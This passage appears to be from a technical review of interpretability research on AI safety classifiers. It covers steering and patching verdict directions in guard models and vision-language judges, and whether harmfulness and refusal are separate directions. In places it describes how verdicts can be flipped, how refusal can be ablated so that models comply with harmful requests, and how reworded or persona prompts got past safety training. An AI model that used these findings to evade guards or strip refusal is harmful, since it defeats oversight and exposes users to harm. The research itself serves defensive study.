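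The guard's training data may partly explain why it depends on harm being explicit. Qwen had language models write training prompts for each harm category around a list of relevant keywords. It also paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar structure, such as a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake. This pairing stops the word "make" from predicting the label, but "bomb" still predicts it perfectly. The pairs remove a shortcut based on sentence structure without teaching the guard to recognise harm that the prompt doesn't name.

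### The missing test on harmless requests

Karne applied the steering direction only to harmful requests and gives no flag rates for harmless requests steered the same way. The guard may therefore flag a request only when it has both harmful content and blunt wording, or the steering may make it flag any request.

If the push raises the verdict scores of harmful and harmless requests equally, it has the same effect as lowering the threshold. This could happen because the guard counts bluntness towards the verdict for every request, or because the vector simply favours the "unsafe" label. Checking whether the push also changes the guard's answer to an unrelated question would help distinguish these explanations. If scores rise more for harmful requests, bluntness strengthens the guard's response to harm. If they rise more for harmless requests, the push makes the guard worse at distinguishing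 harmful requests from harmless ones.

Direct wording alone doesn't seem to be enough to make Qwen3Guard flag a request. It flagged 1.4% of 2,000 harmless prompts in their original wording, and 0.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, which are direct and contain alarming words. So if steering at the direction's natural size made the guard flag most harmless requests, it would have an effect that direct wording doesn't have in practice.

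In earlier work on abusive-language classifiers, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) ran a test close to the one Karne's experiment lacks. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, they asked why classifiers trained before the COVID-19 pandemic missed much of the anti-Asian abuse that followed. A concept activation vector represents a concept as a direction computed from examples. They computed each vector by averaging the classifier's activations on five examples of either explicit abuse, which contains insults or profanity, or implicit abuse, and repeated this with 1,000 random selections. They then calculated whether a tiny push along each vector would raise the "abusive" score of 2,000 random tweets.

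For two general classifiers, the explicit vectors raised the scores of 92% and 96% of the tweets on average, while the implicit vectors raised the scores of 0% to 32%. For a classifier trained on pandemic tweets with mostly implicit abuse, the implicit vectors raised the scores of 70% to 87%. These differences match the classifiers' performance, as the general ones had F1 scores of 65 to 69 on a mostly explicit dataset and 27 to 29 on a mostly implicit one.

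This is weaker evidence about wording than Karne's, because the explicit and implicit examples were different messages rather than two versions of the same message. The vectors were also plain averages with nothing subtracted, so they contain whatever the examples share, including their topic. Nejadgholi and colleagues had first tried the usual method, which trains a linear classifier to separate the examples from random text, but the results varied so much with the choice of random text that the team could not reproduce them.

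A concept can raise the score of nearly every input without outweighing everything else in the text. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) tested whether negative emotion outweighs the rest of the text. Negative emotion often accompanies abuse but doesn't make a sentence abusive. They collected 280 sentences that all described a group in very negative terms. Half were hateful, and half objected to such descriptions. One classifier, TweetEval, gave both halves similar scores, and its accuracy averaged over all thresholds was 50%, no better than guessing. The other two classifiers reached about 60%.

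Pushing activations towards the concept raised every input's abuse score in both TweetEval and Jigsaw, one of the two better classifiers. The average increase was 0.15 in TweetEval but only 0.04 in Jigsaw, no larger than for random concepts. The sign of the change alone would not have shown this difference. The equivalent test for Qwen3Guard would take harmful and harmless requests that are all blunt, or that have all received the same push, and measure how well the verdict scores still separate them.

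### Training on both sides of the label

If wording affects the verdict because it correlates with the training labels, changing that correlation should change the verdicts. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests, kept 197 for testing, and reset the threshold to a 1% false-positive rate each time. The table shows recall on the 105 indirect test requests that Gemma answers, two false-positive rates, and average recall on 24 other benchmarks.

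| Training data | Recall, indirect | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest flagged | Recall, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
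| The same, plus harmless requests with harm words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

The harmless training data consisted of ordinary prompts in all but the last two rows. When only the harmful requests came at three levels, the guard learned to associate indirectness with harm and flagged 16% of harmless indirect prompts. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels nearly eliminated these false positives but lowered recall by 9 points. The same model wrote the training and test versions, so part of the gain could come from the guard recognising that model's style, but recall also improved on benchmarks from other sources.

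False positives on alarming vocabulary were harder to fix. Every fine-tuned guard in the table flagged more of XSTest's harmless questions than the original guard did. Among the fine-tuned guards, the one in the last row flagged the fewest, because Karne added harmless requests with harm words at all three levels and penalized changes to the original guard's output on harmless text. A more obvious remedy was to train on the requests in their original wording plus 1,350 harmless prompts that sound harmful, but this reduced recall on the indirect requests to 4%. Many of those prompts were indirect, so the guard appears to have learned to associate indirect wording with safe requests.

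Llama Guard 3 responded the same way, but with larger side effects. Using harmful requests at three levels raised its recall from 5% to 99%, but it then flagged 38% of harmless indirect prompts. Adding harmless requests at the same levels cut that rate to 1.3% and lowered recall to 91%. The resulting guard flagged 30% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 1.6%.

Training on both sides also changed the harm reading inside Qwen3Guard. Before training, the reading was 0.72 standard deviations higher for indirect requests that Gemma refused than for those it answered. After training, the gap was 0.12 standard deviations, and the share of answered requests above the reading's threshold had risen from 13% to 95%. These numbers come from one training run and include the requests used in training, so the change on new requests may be smaller.

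Fine-tuning shows that training data can make a guard depend more or less on explicitness, but it doesn't show how the original guard reached its verdicts. Steering the guard again after training on both sides would connect the two results. If the explicitness direction then flipped far fewer verdicts, at a strength where the original guard's flag rate is well below 100%, that would be good evidence that training had weakened the same dependence that steering exploited.

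## Has a verdict direction been found that survives rewording?

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found the best candidate in three vision-language models that they asked for yes/no safety verdicts. Each model has a direction that sets the verdict, barely changes when the instruction is reworded, and works whether the hazard is in the text or the image. In the two models where they could test this, the direction kept most of its meaning when "Yes" and "No" swapped roles. But these are general models, not trained guards, and the direction follows their wrong verdicts as well as their right ones.

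### Pairs that differ in one word or one image region

The benchmark, SSU-Bench, has 117 pairs of inputs, each consisting of an image and a request. Every image and every request is harmless by itself, but in each pair one combination is safe and the other is unsafe. The 57 text pairs share an image and differ in one word of the request, as in the railing example. In another text pair, one request is about mixing the product in the picture with water, and the other is about mixing it with ammonia. The 60 image pairs share a request and differ only inside one edited region, whose median size is 2.65% of the image. The edit turns a traffic light red in one pair and adds a crack to a helmet in another.

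This design limits wording confounds. Both sides of an image pair have the same text, so the wording of the request can't contribute to a direction computed from image pairs. Both sides of a text pair have the same image, and the word that changes usually differs from pair to pair. If both sets give the same direction, it can't mainly represent a phrase or something visible in the images.

Some of the changed words hint at danger even without the image. Qwen2.5-VL-32B judged 23 of the text pairs correctly without the image and 43 with it, InternVL3-8B judged 16 and 39, and Gemma-3-12B judged 10 and 28. A pair counts as correct only if the model calls the safe input safe and the unsafe input unsafe. The models judged 28, 15 and 23 of the image pairs correctly, in the same order.

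Only pairs that the model judges correctly contribute to the direction, so the samples are small and the two sides of every pair differ in the model's verdict as well as in actual safety. This makes it a verdict direction by construction. Separate tests are needed to determine whether it represents anything beyond the answer the model is about to give.

### Tracing the verdict with activation patching

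Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that this traces only what differs between the two inputs. For example, copying activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" can show where a model handles the landmark. It can't reveal parts of the model that respond the same way to both prompts, such as those that detect English text.

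Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues copied activations from the safe input of each pair into the run on the unsafe one, at one layer at a time. They measured the result as recovery:

R = (P′ − Pᵤ) / (Pₛ − Pᵤ)

Here Pₛ and Pᵤ are the probabilities of "safe" for the safe and the unsafe input, and P′ is the probability of "safe" for the unsafe input after patching. If Pᵤ is 0.1, Pₛ is 0.9 and P′ is 0.5, the recovery is 0.5.

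In early layers, patching the changed word restores the safe verdict almost completely, because the two inputs don't yet differ anywhere else. Patching the edited image region gives an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, compared with at most 0.02 for the same number of random image parts. In middle layers, the effect moves to the text after the changed word or image, where recovery peaks at 0.52 to 0.94. This text is the same in both inputs, so its activations can differ only through information carried over from the changed part.

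Patching the final token has almost no effect in earlier layers (0.01 to 0.03), then abruptly restores nearly the whole safe verdict in later ones (0.91 to 0.96). The handoff layer is the first layer where patching this token gives an average recovery above 0.5. In the three models, it is layer 45 of 64, 19 of 28 and 26 of 48 for text pairs, and layer 44, 18 and 26 for image pairs. Across all three, 153 of 160 individual pairs cross 0.5 within one layer of the corresponding handoff layer.

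Blocking attention between positions confirms the route. The final token doesn't need to attend directly to the changed word or the image, since blocking that attention preserves at least 92% of the verdict gap, the difference in verdict score between the two inputs of a pair. Blocking its attention to the text in between, in the layers around the handoff, leaves only 18% to 73% of the gap.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) proves, for idealised connections, that patching one place at a time can miss interactions. Two explanations may make the same predictions when a single component changes but different ones when two change together. The paper also tested a known pair of attention heads in the small model GPT-2, where changing the first altered the effect of the second by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size. In the safety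 judges, patching the final token works even though every other position keeps its unsafe activations, so those positions can have little influence after the handoff.

Language models that judge which of two answers is better also form their verdicts well before the last layer. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) patched 41 such models, and the verdict first flipped at a median of 58% of the model's depth, within the 54% to 70% range of the handoff layers above. But when the judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed at 90% to 100% of the depth. A guard model also assesses one input at a time, so its handoff could come later.

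### Steering at the natural scale

The verdict direction is the difference in mean activations at the final token, safe minus unsafe. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues left each pair out of the average when testing it, so no pair contributed to the direction that flipped its own verdict.

Adding the direction once to the final token of an unsafe input, at the natural scale of α = 1, gave a peak recovery of at least 1.0 in every model. Halving the strength lowered the peaks to between 0.26 and 0.61, and random directions of the same length never gave a recovery above 0.05. Steering therefore worked without the larger scale that Shih and colleagues' function vectors needed.

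Steering also had about the same effect as patching at each layer. Patching transfers everything that distinguishes the two final-token activations, while steering adds only the average difference over other pairs. That average is therefore enough to change the verdict, and the details of a particular pair contribute little.

### How far the direction moves when the inputs change

The table gives the cosine between verdict directions at the handoff layer. The first two rows show how much the direction varies between random halves of the same pairs.

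| Comparison | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the text pairs | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Two halves of the image pairs | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Two wordings of the instruction | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Image or a caption of it | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Text pairs or image pairs | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Original or held-out text pairs | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The instruction test is easier to pass than it sounds. One wording asks whether "the image-prompt combination" is safe, and the other asks whether the image and the prompt are safe "when considered together". Most of the remaining text is identical. The instruction is also the same on both sides of every pair, so its effect largely cancels. The high cosines therefore don't contradict Noël's much lower ones, which came from pairs whose two sides differed in framing.

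Some verdicts changed with the wording. The models judged 43, 39 and 28 text pairs correctly under the first wording and 47, 36 and 31 under the second. A model's verdicts can therefore change while its verdict direction stays almost the same, for instance if the new wording raises or lowers all its scores.

Comparing text pairs with image pairs is a more demanding test, because the two sets share no requests or images. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues say the cosine between the two directions, 0.92, is as high as the cosine between two halves of one set. This slightly overstates the agreement, because each half contains fewer pairs and so gives a noisier direction. Correcting for noise with the formulas for resampling and rewording raises the cosine to about 0.94 or 0.95, still an angle of nearly 20 degrees. The two directions are therefore close but probably not identical.

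The difference hardly affects the verdict. The image-pair and text-pair directions each flip verdicts on the other kind of pair, starting within one layer of the handoff. This also holds for text pairs that a model gets wrong both without an image and with a plain grey one. In those pairs the alarming word isn't enough by itself, so the direction can't depend only on such words.

They tested the direction on another group's data, using MSSBench, the benchmark from *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024). Its chat portion has 1,200 image-query combinations, half of them safe. These form 600 pairs, each with one query and two different images that aren't edits of one another. On the 107, 72 and 191 pairs that the models judged correctly, the direction from SSU-Bench image pairs gave a peak recovery of 1.01 to 1.14. An activation's position along this direction also predicted the models' verdicts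 on all 600 pairs with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

The held-out pairs in the table are 46 text pairs that the team wrote after finalizing every analysis. The original directions flipped the verdicts on these pairs, starting within one layer of the handoff. A language model reviewer judged 15 of the pairs ambiguous or otherwise questionable, and excluding them did not change the results.

Of two newer models, Gemma-4-26B has the more similar text-pair and image-pair directions, with a cosine of 0.90 to 0.92. In Muse Glimmer, the cosine is 0.72 at the handoff layer for text pairs and 0.83 one layer later, but that estimate uses only 13 text pairs. In both models, each direction still flips the other set's verdicts.

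These tests show that the direction is stable across instructions, kinds of evidence and datasets. They don't show whether it is also stable across levels of explicitness, because none of them involved rewriting the requests. Karne did this when comparing indirect and blunt versions.

### When "Yes" means unsafe

Under the normal instruction, "Yes" always means "safe", so a direction for saying "Yes" would pass every test so far, including transfer to MSSBench. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues separated the answer from the verdict by reversing the instruction, telling the models to answer "Yes" if the combination was unsafe and "No" if it was safe.

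Suppose the original direction is the sum of a part s for safety and a part y for the answer word. Inverting the instruction leaves s unchanged and reverses y:

- original instruction: d₁ = s + y
- inverted instruction: d₂ = s − y

If s and y are at right angles, the cosine between d₁ and d₂ is (|s|² − |y|²) / (|s|² + |y|²). It is 1 for a pure safety direction, −1 for a pure answer-word direction, and 0 for an equal mixture. The share of the squared length that comes from y is therefore (1 − cosine) / 2.

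At the handoff layer, Qwen2.5-VL had a cosine of 0.78 for text pairs and 0.80 for image pairs, while Gemma-3 had 0.79 for text pairs and 0.67 for image pairs. If the answer word alone lowered these cosines, it would account for about 10% to 17% of the squared length. Its true share may be smaller, since sampling noise and the change of instruction also lower the cosine.

The steering test is more direct. While the models worked under the inverted instruction, the team added the *original* direction to the final token of each unsafe input. If that direction encoded the answer word, it would have pushed the models towards "Yes", which now meant unsafe. At the handoff layer, the verdict instead moved towards safe, now "No", in all 65 text and image pairs of Qwen2.5-VL and in 45 of 47 pairs of Gemma-3.

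Measured over both inputs of a pair, the push had only 28% to 58% of the effect it had under the original instruction. If the effects of the two parts of the direction add up, and the later layers respond equally strongly under both instructions, the answer word contributes 21% to 36% of the original effect. That is more than its share of the squared length, which is possible because a classifier can be more sensitive to one part than the other. But the later layers may respond less strongly when the instruction is unusual, in which case the 21% to 36% estimate is too high.

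Two to four layers after the handoff, the same test gives the opposite result, and the direction pushes the verdict towards "Yes". The meaning of a steering result therefore depends on the layer. Under the normal instruction, steering at the handoff layer and steering a few layers later both make the classifier label an unsafe input as safe, so a researcher who never swapped the answers would see no difference.

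InternVL3 is missing from this test because it couldn't follow the inverted instruction, judging only five text pairs and three image pairs correctly. Neutral labels might have been easier for it. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), which examines probes for correct answers, uses such labels, replacing "Yes" and "No" with "X" and "Y" and counterbalancing what the letters stand for.

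Text-only judges show a similar split. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced which connections five models use to rate a text from 1 to 5 and to give it a label such as "Yes" or "No". The models use shared components for both formats in the middle and later layers, then separate ones near the output. In one comparison on Gemma-3-12B, three attention heads served both formats, nine only the ratings and five only the labels. Paraphrasing the instructions changed the traced connections about as little as resampling the data did. The tasks covered grammar, meaning, sentiment and answer quality, but not safety.

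### Removing the direction

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tested whether the direction was necessary by ablating it in the five layers around the handoff, at every position from the changed word or image onwards. The table shows how much of the verdict gap remained.

| Direction removed | Text pairs | Image pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict direction, Qwen2.5-VL | 19% | 28% |
| Verdict direction, InternVL3 | 10% | 10% |
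| Verdict direction, Gemma-3 | 6% | −1% |
| "Yes" minus "No" in the output layer, all models | 98% to 100% | 98% to 100% |
| Random directions, all models | 92% to 101% | 92% to 101% |

So at this stage the models have little else to distinguish the two inputs by. When the team continued the ablation to the last layer, at most 6% of the gap remained and both inputs of a pair got the same verdict. As in the two-dimensional example, ablation doesn't make the model neutral. Qwen2.5-VL gave both inputs of the text pairs a "safe" probability of 0.00, and both inputs of the image pairs a probability of 1.00.

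The comparison with the output layer's "Yes" minus "No" direction is weak evidence that the verdict direction is about safety rather than the answer word. The cosine between the two directions is only 0.01 to 0.06 at the handoff layer, but it is still only 0.05 to 0.22 at the last layer, where the difference between the activations must produce the answer word. The middle layers could also represent the coming answer in a form that later layers translate. The inverted instruction is much better evidence that the direction is about safety.

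To test whether the verdict direction is specific to safety, each image pair also has a perception question, such as whether the traffic light is red. The correct answer is "No" for the safe image and "Yes" for the unsafe one. The final token begins to carry this answer at almost the same layers as the safety verdict (44, 20 and 26). The cosine between the perception and verdict directions would be close to 1 if both represented the visible change, and close to −1 if both represented the answer word, because the two questions have opposite correct answers. The cosines were −0.40, −0.46 and −0.03. The verdict direction is therefore not a general direction for what the image shows or for the next answer, although the negative values suggest that both directions partly represent the answer word in two of the models.

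### A direction that follows the model's mistakes

Together, the three models called 78 unsafe images safe, but in 61 of these cases they answered the perception question correctly. A model may recognise that a helmet is cracked and still approve of wearing it for a bike ride.

In these cases, the final token hardly moves along the verdict direction. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues measured the shift from the safe to the unsafe image as a percentage of the average shift in correctly judged pairs. It was 13% to 24% for 59 hazards that the models perceived but failed to flag, and 1% to 3% for hazards they didn't perceive. Reading the direction therefore shows what the model will decide, but it would seldom show that the decision is wrong. A probe trained on the last layer ranked inputs by their true safety about as well as the model's own score did, and their AUROCs were within 0.03 of each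 other.

A model's activations can contain more accurate information than its verdict. On a benchmark where the worse answer looks better, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that 50 judges agreed with human labels 46% of the time, while probes trained on the judges' activations agreed 85% of the time. Controlling for length, position and other surface features lowered the probes' agreement to 69%, still well above chance. A direction computed only from correctly judged pairs can't distinguish this information from the verdict, because the two agree in every pair.

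Information about the perceived hazards is lost on the way to the final token. In the text after the image, the missed hazards produced 75% to 85% of the usual shift (again, the average in correctly judged pairs) when the model answered the perception question, but only 9% to 20% when it judged safety. The team therefore tried to strengthen the transfer from the image to this text. They calculated how strongly each part of the image would push the text towards unsafe, then multiplied the text's attention weights on the top 10% of these parts by 32. They chose the settings on half of the image pairs and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

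| Intervention | Pairs judged correctly (of 180) | Missed hazards recovered (of 59) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 |
| Steering towards unsafe | 66 | 14 |
| More attention to the whole image | 77 | 12 |
| Shifted threshold | 78 | 18 |
| More attention to selected parts | 93 | 32 |

Steering recovered 14 hazards but didn't increase the number of correctly judged pairs. It mostly moves the scores for the safe and unsafe images together, which has much the same effect as changing the threshold, and it can't restore a difference between the images that never reached the final token. The attention fix acts earlier, where that difference is still available, and it raised the AUROC in all three models, from 0.83 to 0.87, 0.77 to 0.82 and 0.79 to 0.80. Applying the same attention boost in later layers recovered only one hazard.

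The fix also newly flagged 15 of 142 safe images, compared with 12 for the shifted threshold. The threshold may deserve a better test, because all three models shared one value. The median score gap between the two images of a pair is 17.4 in Gemma-3 but 8.6 and 7.1 in the other two models, and the threshold recovered no hazards in Gemma-3. Still, choosing a separate threshold for each model couldn't have improved the AUROC.

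So a direction can control a classifier's verdict almost completely and still be a poor place to correct that verdict. Subtracting the direction also makes the models' free-form answers warn of risks more often, but this too changes only how the models use the information that reaches the direction.

### Swapping the reasoning of a trained guard

SSU-Bench covers everyday risks and ordinary users, and the models that judged it were not trained as guards. A trained guard's verdict may depend more on vocabulary and tone, as Karne found when an explicitness direction flipped Qwen3Guard's verdict. One could test whether a guard's verdict direction survives that kind of rewording by computing it twice, once from blunt harmful requests and once from indirect ones, each contrasted with harmless requests worded the same way.

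The closest intervention so far in a trained guard replaces much more than one direction. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, built LR-GUARD on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The guard processes 32 special tokens after the request instead of writing out its reasoning: 8 for the case that the request is safe, 8 for the case that it is unsafe, and 16 for weighing the two. Training pushed the activations at these tokens towards those of a teacher model that reasons in text.

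To test whether the tokens influence the verdict, Islam and colleagues replaced the tokens' activations, at the input of every layer, with those from another request of similar length that the guard had classified correctly. The probability of the correct label rose on average when the other request had the same true label, and generally fell when it had the opposite label. The guard's later computation therefore depends on these activations. The measure is a change in probability, so it doesn't show how many verdicts flipped.

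The experiment provides little evidence about a single direction, because each swap overwrites about 4.2 million numbers (32 tokens × 32 layers × 4,096 numbers per activation). *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of models that reuse the same layers, warns that copying a whole activation may transfer several properties together. Here, these could include the other request's topic, its bluntness, or the phrases that make it unsafe, as well as its label. The donors were all correctly classified, while the recipients included some of the guard's mistakes, which would explain the rise after same-label swaps.

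Same-label swaps can help separate the label from everything else. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a safety monitor for AI agents, uses only such swaps and also matches the examples by length, so a changed verdict must come from something other than the label. A further test in LR-GUARD would be to transfer only the component along a difference-in-means direction for the label. If that had nearly the same effect as the full swap, just as steering had nearly the same effect as patching in the vision-language models, it would be evidence for a single verdict direction.

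*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows another way narrow patches can mislead. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and y. The safe and unsafe inputs differ by 1 in x, which later layers ignore, and have the same y, which later layers use. Patching only along the diagonal (1, 1) changes both x and y by 0.5. The verdict changes because y has changed, even though y was the same for both inputs and so can't explain their different verdicts. Patching along the mean difference, (1, 0), would correctly have no effect. An optimiser searching for the direction that changes the verdict most could easily settle on the diagonal.

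## Are judging a request harmful and refusing it the same direction?

In the models tested so far, judging a request harmful and refusing it are different directions, although steering a model along the "harmful" direction usually makes it refuse as well. The difference matters because most published safety directions come from chat models, which are supposed to refuse harmful requests, while a safety classifier only judges them. If the two directions were the same, everything researchers have learned about refusal would also be evidence about judgement.

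Arditi and colleagues introduced the refusal direction in 2024. They computed it by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones, at the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. Adding it made models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones. They concluded that a single direction mediates refusal. Other researchers often went further and used the same direction to measure how harmful a model judges a request to be.

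Contrasting harmful with harmless instructions doesn't show whether judging a request harmful and refusing it are the same direction. Chat models refuse most plainly harmful instructions and answer most harmless ones, so harm and refusal are strongly correlated (r close to 1). The difference between the mean activations for the two sets of instructions could therefore represent harm, refusal, or both.

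### Two positions in the same prompt

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, added harmful requests that the models accept and harmless requests that they refuse. They read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few template tokens later. At each position, they checked whether the added requests were closer to the harmful requests that the models refused or to the harmless ones that they accepted.

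| Position | Accepted harmful requests are closer to | Refused harmless requests are closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Last token of the prompt | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the last token of the request, activations group by whether the request is harmful. The harmfulness direction is the mean activation there for harmful requests minus the mean for harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, activations group by whether the model refuses, and the refusal direction taken there separates refused requests from accepted ones. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions.

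Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse it. The refusal rate therefore can't distinguish them, just as a flipped verdict couldn't distinguish the harm classifier from the bluntness classifier.

### Asking the model about the request

The reply inversion task separates judging a request harmful from refusing it by making the two call for different replies. Zhao and colleagues embedded each request in a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that considers the request harmful should therefore answer "Certainly", a word that normally begins a helpful reply.

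| Request | Direction added | Usual reply | Reply after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmfulness | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Refusal | No | No |
| Harmful | Harmfulness, reversed | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Refusal | Certainly | No |

The last row is the most informative. Adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", which in this task means the request is harmless. If the direction represented harm, the answer would have stayed "Certainly".

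A change in how the model judges the request explains both the first and third rows and why the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse ordinary requests. If the direction instead favoured the answer word "Certainly", that would explain the two rows but not the refusals, because "Certainly" would begin a helpful reply to an ordinary request. The results don't show what the judgement depends on, because the task doesn't separate harm from alarming or blunt wording.

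A reader of the authors' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal. The authors agreed that they had counted "No" answers as refusals, and said the refusal direction elicits words that mean refusal, which vary with the context. They expected that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes say something like "No".

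A refusal direction may push a yes/no safety judge toward answering "No". If "No" means "unsafe", as it did in Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' normal instruction, steering with that direction may well produce more "unsafe" verdicts, making the direction appear to represent harm. With the answers swapped, the same push would produce more "safe" verdicts. In their vision-language models, the verdict direction at the handoff layer kept its meaning under such a swap, whereas a pure refusal direction probably would not.

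### Turning the harmfulness direction into a detector

Latent Guard, the detector that Karne later rebuilt, comes from this work. It uses the last token of the request, regardless of whether the chat model goes on to refuse. Zhao and colleagues report that it was 75% accurate on persuasively worded harmful prompts that Qwen2 had answered, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Because all of these prompts are harmful, the figures measure recall and don't account for false positives. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the chat model had wrongly refused, which a detector that tracked refusal would misclassify.

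The harm reading also barely changed when the team fine-tuned chat models to accept harmful instructions. This is further evidence that a model can judge a request harmful without refusing it. The reading does change with wording, however. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar's probes at the same token plausibly tracked how explicit the wording was.

### Is the difference only one of position?

The harmfulness and refusal directions come from different tokens, so token position could account for some of the angle between them. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HARC* by recomputing both directions from the model's reply, averaging over its first 32 tokens. They contrasted harmful replies with benign ones to get the harmfulness direction, and refusals with harmful replies to get the refusal direction. If position explained the angle, the harmfulness direction from the prompt should have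 little in common with the one from the reply.

At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the two harmfulness directions were similar to each other, as were the two refusal directions, but the harmfulness directions were nearly at right angles to the refusal directions. Around layer 12, all four overlapped heavily. Chua and colleagues found the same structure in five model families. Whether judging and refusing look like one direction therefore depends on the layer, and a researcher who studied only the middle layers would probably conclude that they are the same.

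The harmfulness and refusal readings can also move separately, as two kinds of prompt that got past the model's safety training show. Prompts that gave the model a persona lowered the refusal reading but kept the harmfulness reading high. Rewording harmful requests pushed the harmfulness reading below zero but raised the refusal reading, and the model still answered them. This is evidence against the view that the refusal direction alone decides whether a model refuses. It also suggests that a harm detector based on the harmfulness reading could miss reworded requests.

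*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) avoids the problem of position by computing the judgement and refusal directions at the same token, just before the reply. The judgement is moral approval or disapproval of a scenario, which is related to judging a request harmful but not identical to it.

| Model | Cosine between refusal and moral judgement | Chance cosine, 95th percentile |
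|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.51 |

The chance cosines are so high because activations at this token vary in only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, although each activation has thousands of components. Two unrelated directions can easily have a cosine of 0.3 there, so researchers who compare directions at the last token of a prompt shouldn't assume that chance cosines are close to zero.

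The low cosines in OLMo 3 and Llama are better read as an absence of detectable overlap than as active separation, which is how Reblitz-Richardson interprets them. If chance cosines are roughly normally distributed, about a third of unrelated pairs in OLMo 3 would be at least as close to a right angle as the measured pair. The test could also have missed a moderate overlap, since a cosine in that model had to exceed about 0.46 to count as overlap.

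Removing the refusal direction gives stronger evidence. In OLMo 3, it reduced refusals on the test requests from 25% to zero but hardly affected moral judgement scores, which were 0.73 and 0.75 in the two conditions.

### How judgement feeds into refusal

Separate directions can still be causally connected. To test what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo 3. Each patch transferred only the part of the activation within a small set of moral directions, which ranged from one direction to several. Adding directions increased the patch's influence on moral judgement, but its influence on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction produced. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions.

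Adding a harmfulness direction tends to make a model refuse because refusal depends partly on whether the model judges the request harmful. In Llama, however, refusal responded to moral content more broadly, and the result for Qwen was unclear at this sample size.

The two directions also develop differently during training. In OLMo 3, the moral directions were close to their final pretraining form after only 1,000 steps, with a cosine of 0.87 that rose to 0.999 by the end. Chat fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees. The finished chat model's refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the direction from the same contrast before chat training. Noise can't explain this low cosine, because each direction was almost perfectly reproducible from half the prompts. A guard model built on a base model may therefore inherit a representation of harm without inheriting much of a refusal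 direction.

### One direction, several, or a cone?

A model might have many directions for judging harm. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for a single direction in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. For every layer of a model, they found the direction that best separates safe from unsafe texts relative to the spread within each group. They then trained a linear probe at the layer where this direction worked best. With 500 training examples per domain, the better probes reached an F1 of 0.99 on finance. No probe exceeded 0.75 on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech.

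A linear probe with two labels has exactly one weight vector, so it always yields one direction. Ermellino and colleagues fitted a new vector for each domain and each language, so they did not test whether the same vector works for different kinds of harm.

Their causal test has a similar problem. They subtracted the probe's own direction from the activations of unsafe texts, gave the changed activations back to the same probe, and found that nearly all the labels flipped. For a probe f(x) = w · x + b, with ŵ for w scaled to length 1,

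f(x − αŵ) = f(x) − α|w|

The score must fall as α grows no matter what w represents, and every label flips once α is large enough. The language model never processes the changed activation, so the result is not evidence of how the model uses the direction.

For refusal, two groups argue for several directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for cones. A cone here is the set of all mixtures

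r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

of n basis vectors at right angles, such that every direction in the set affects refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Larger cones contained more directions that worked poorly, though less so in larger models.

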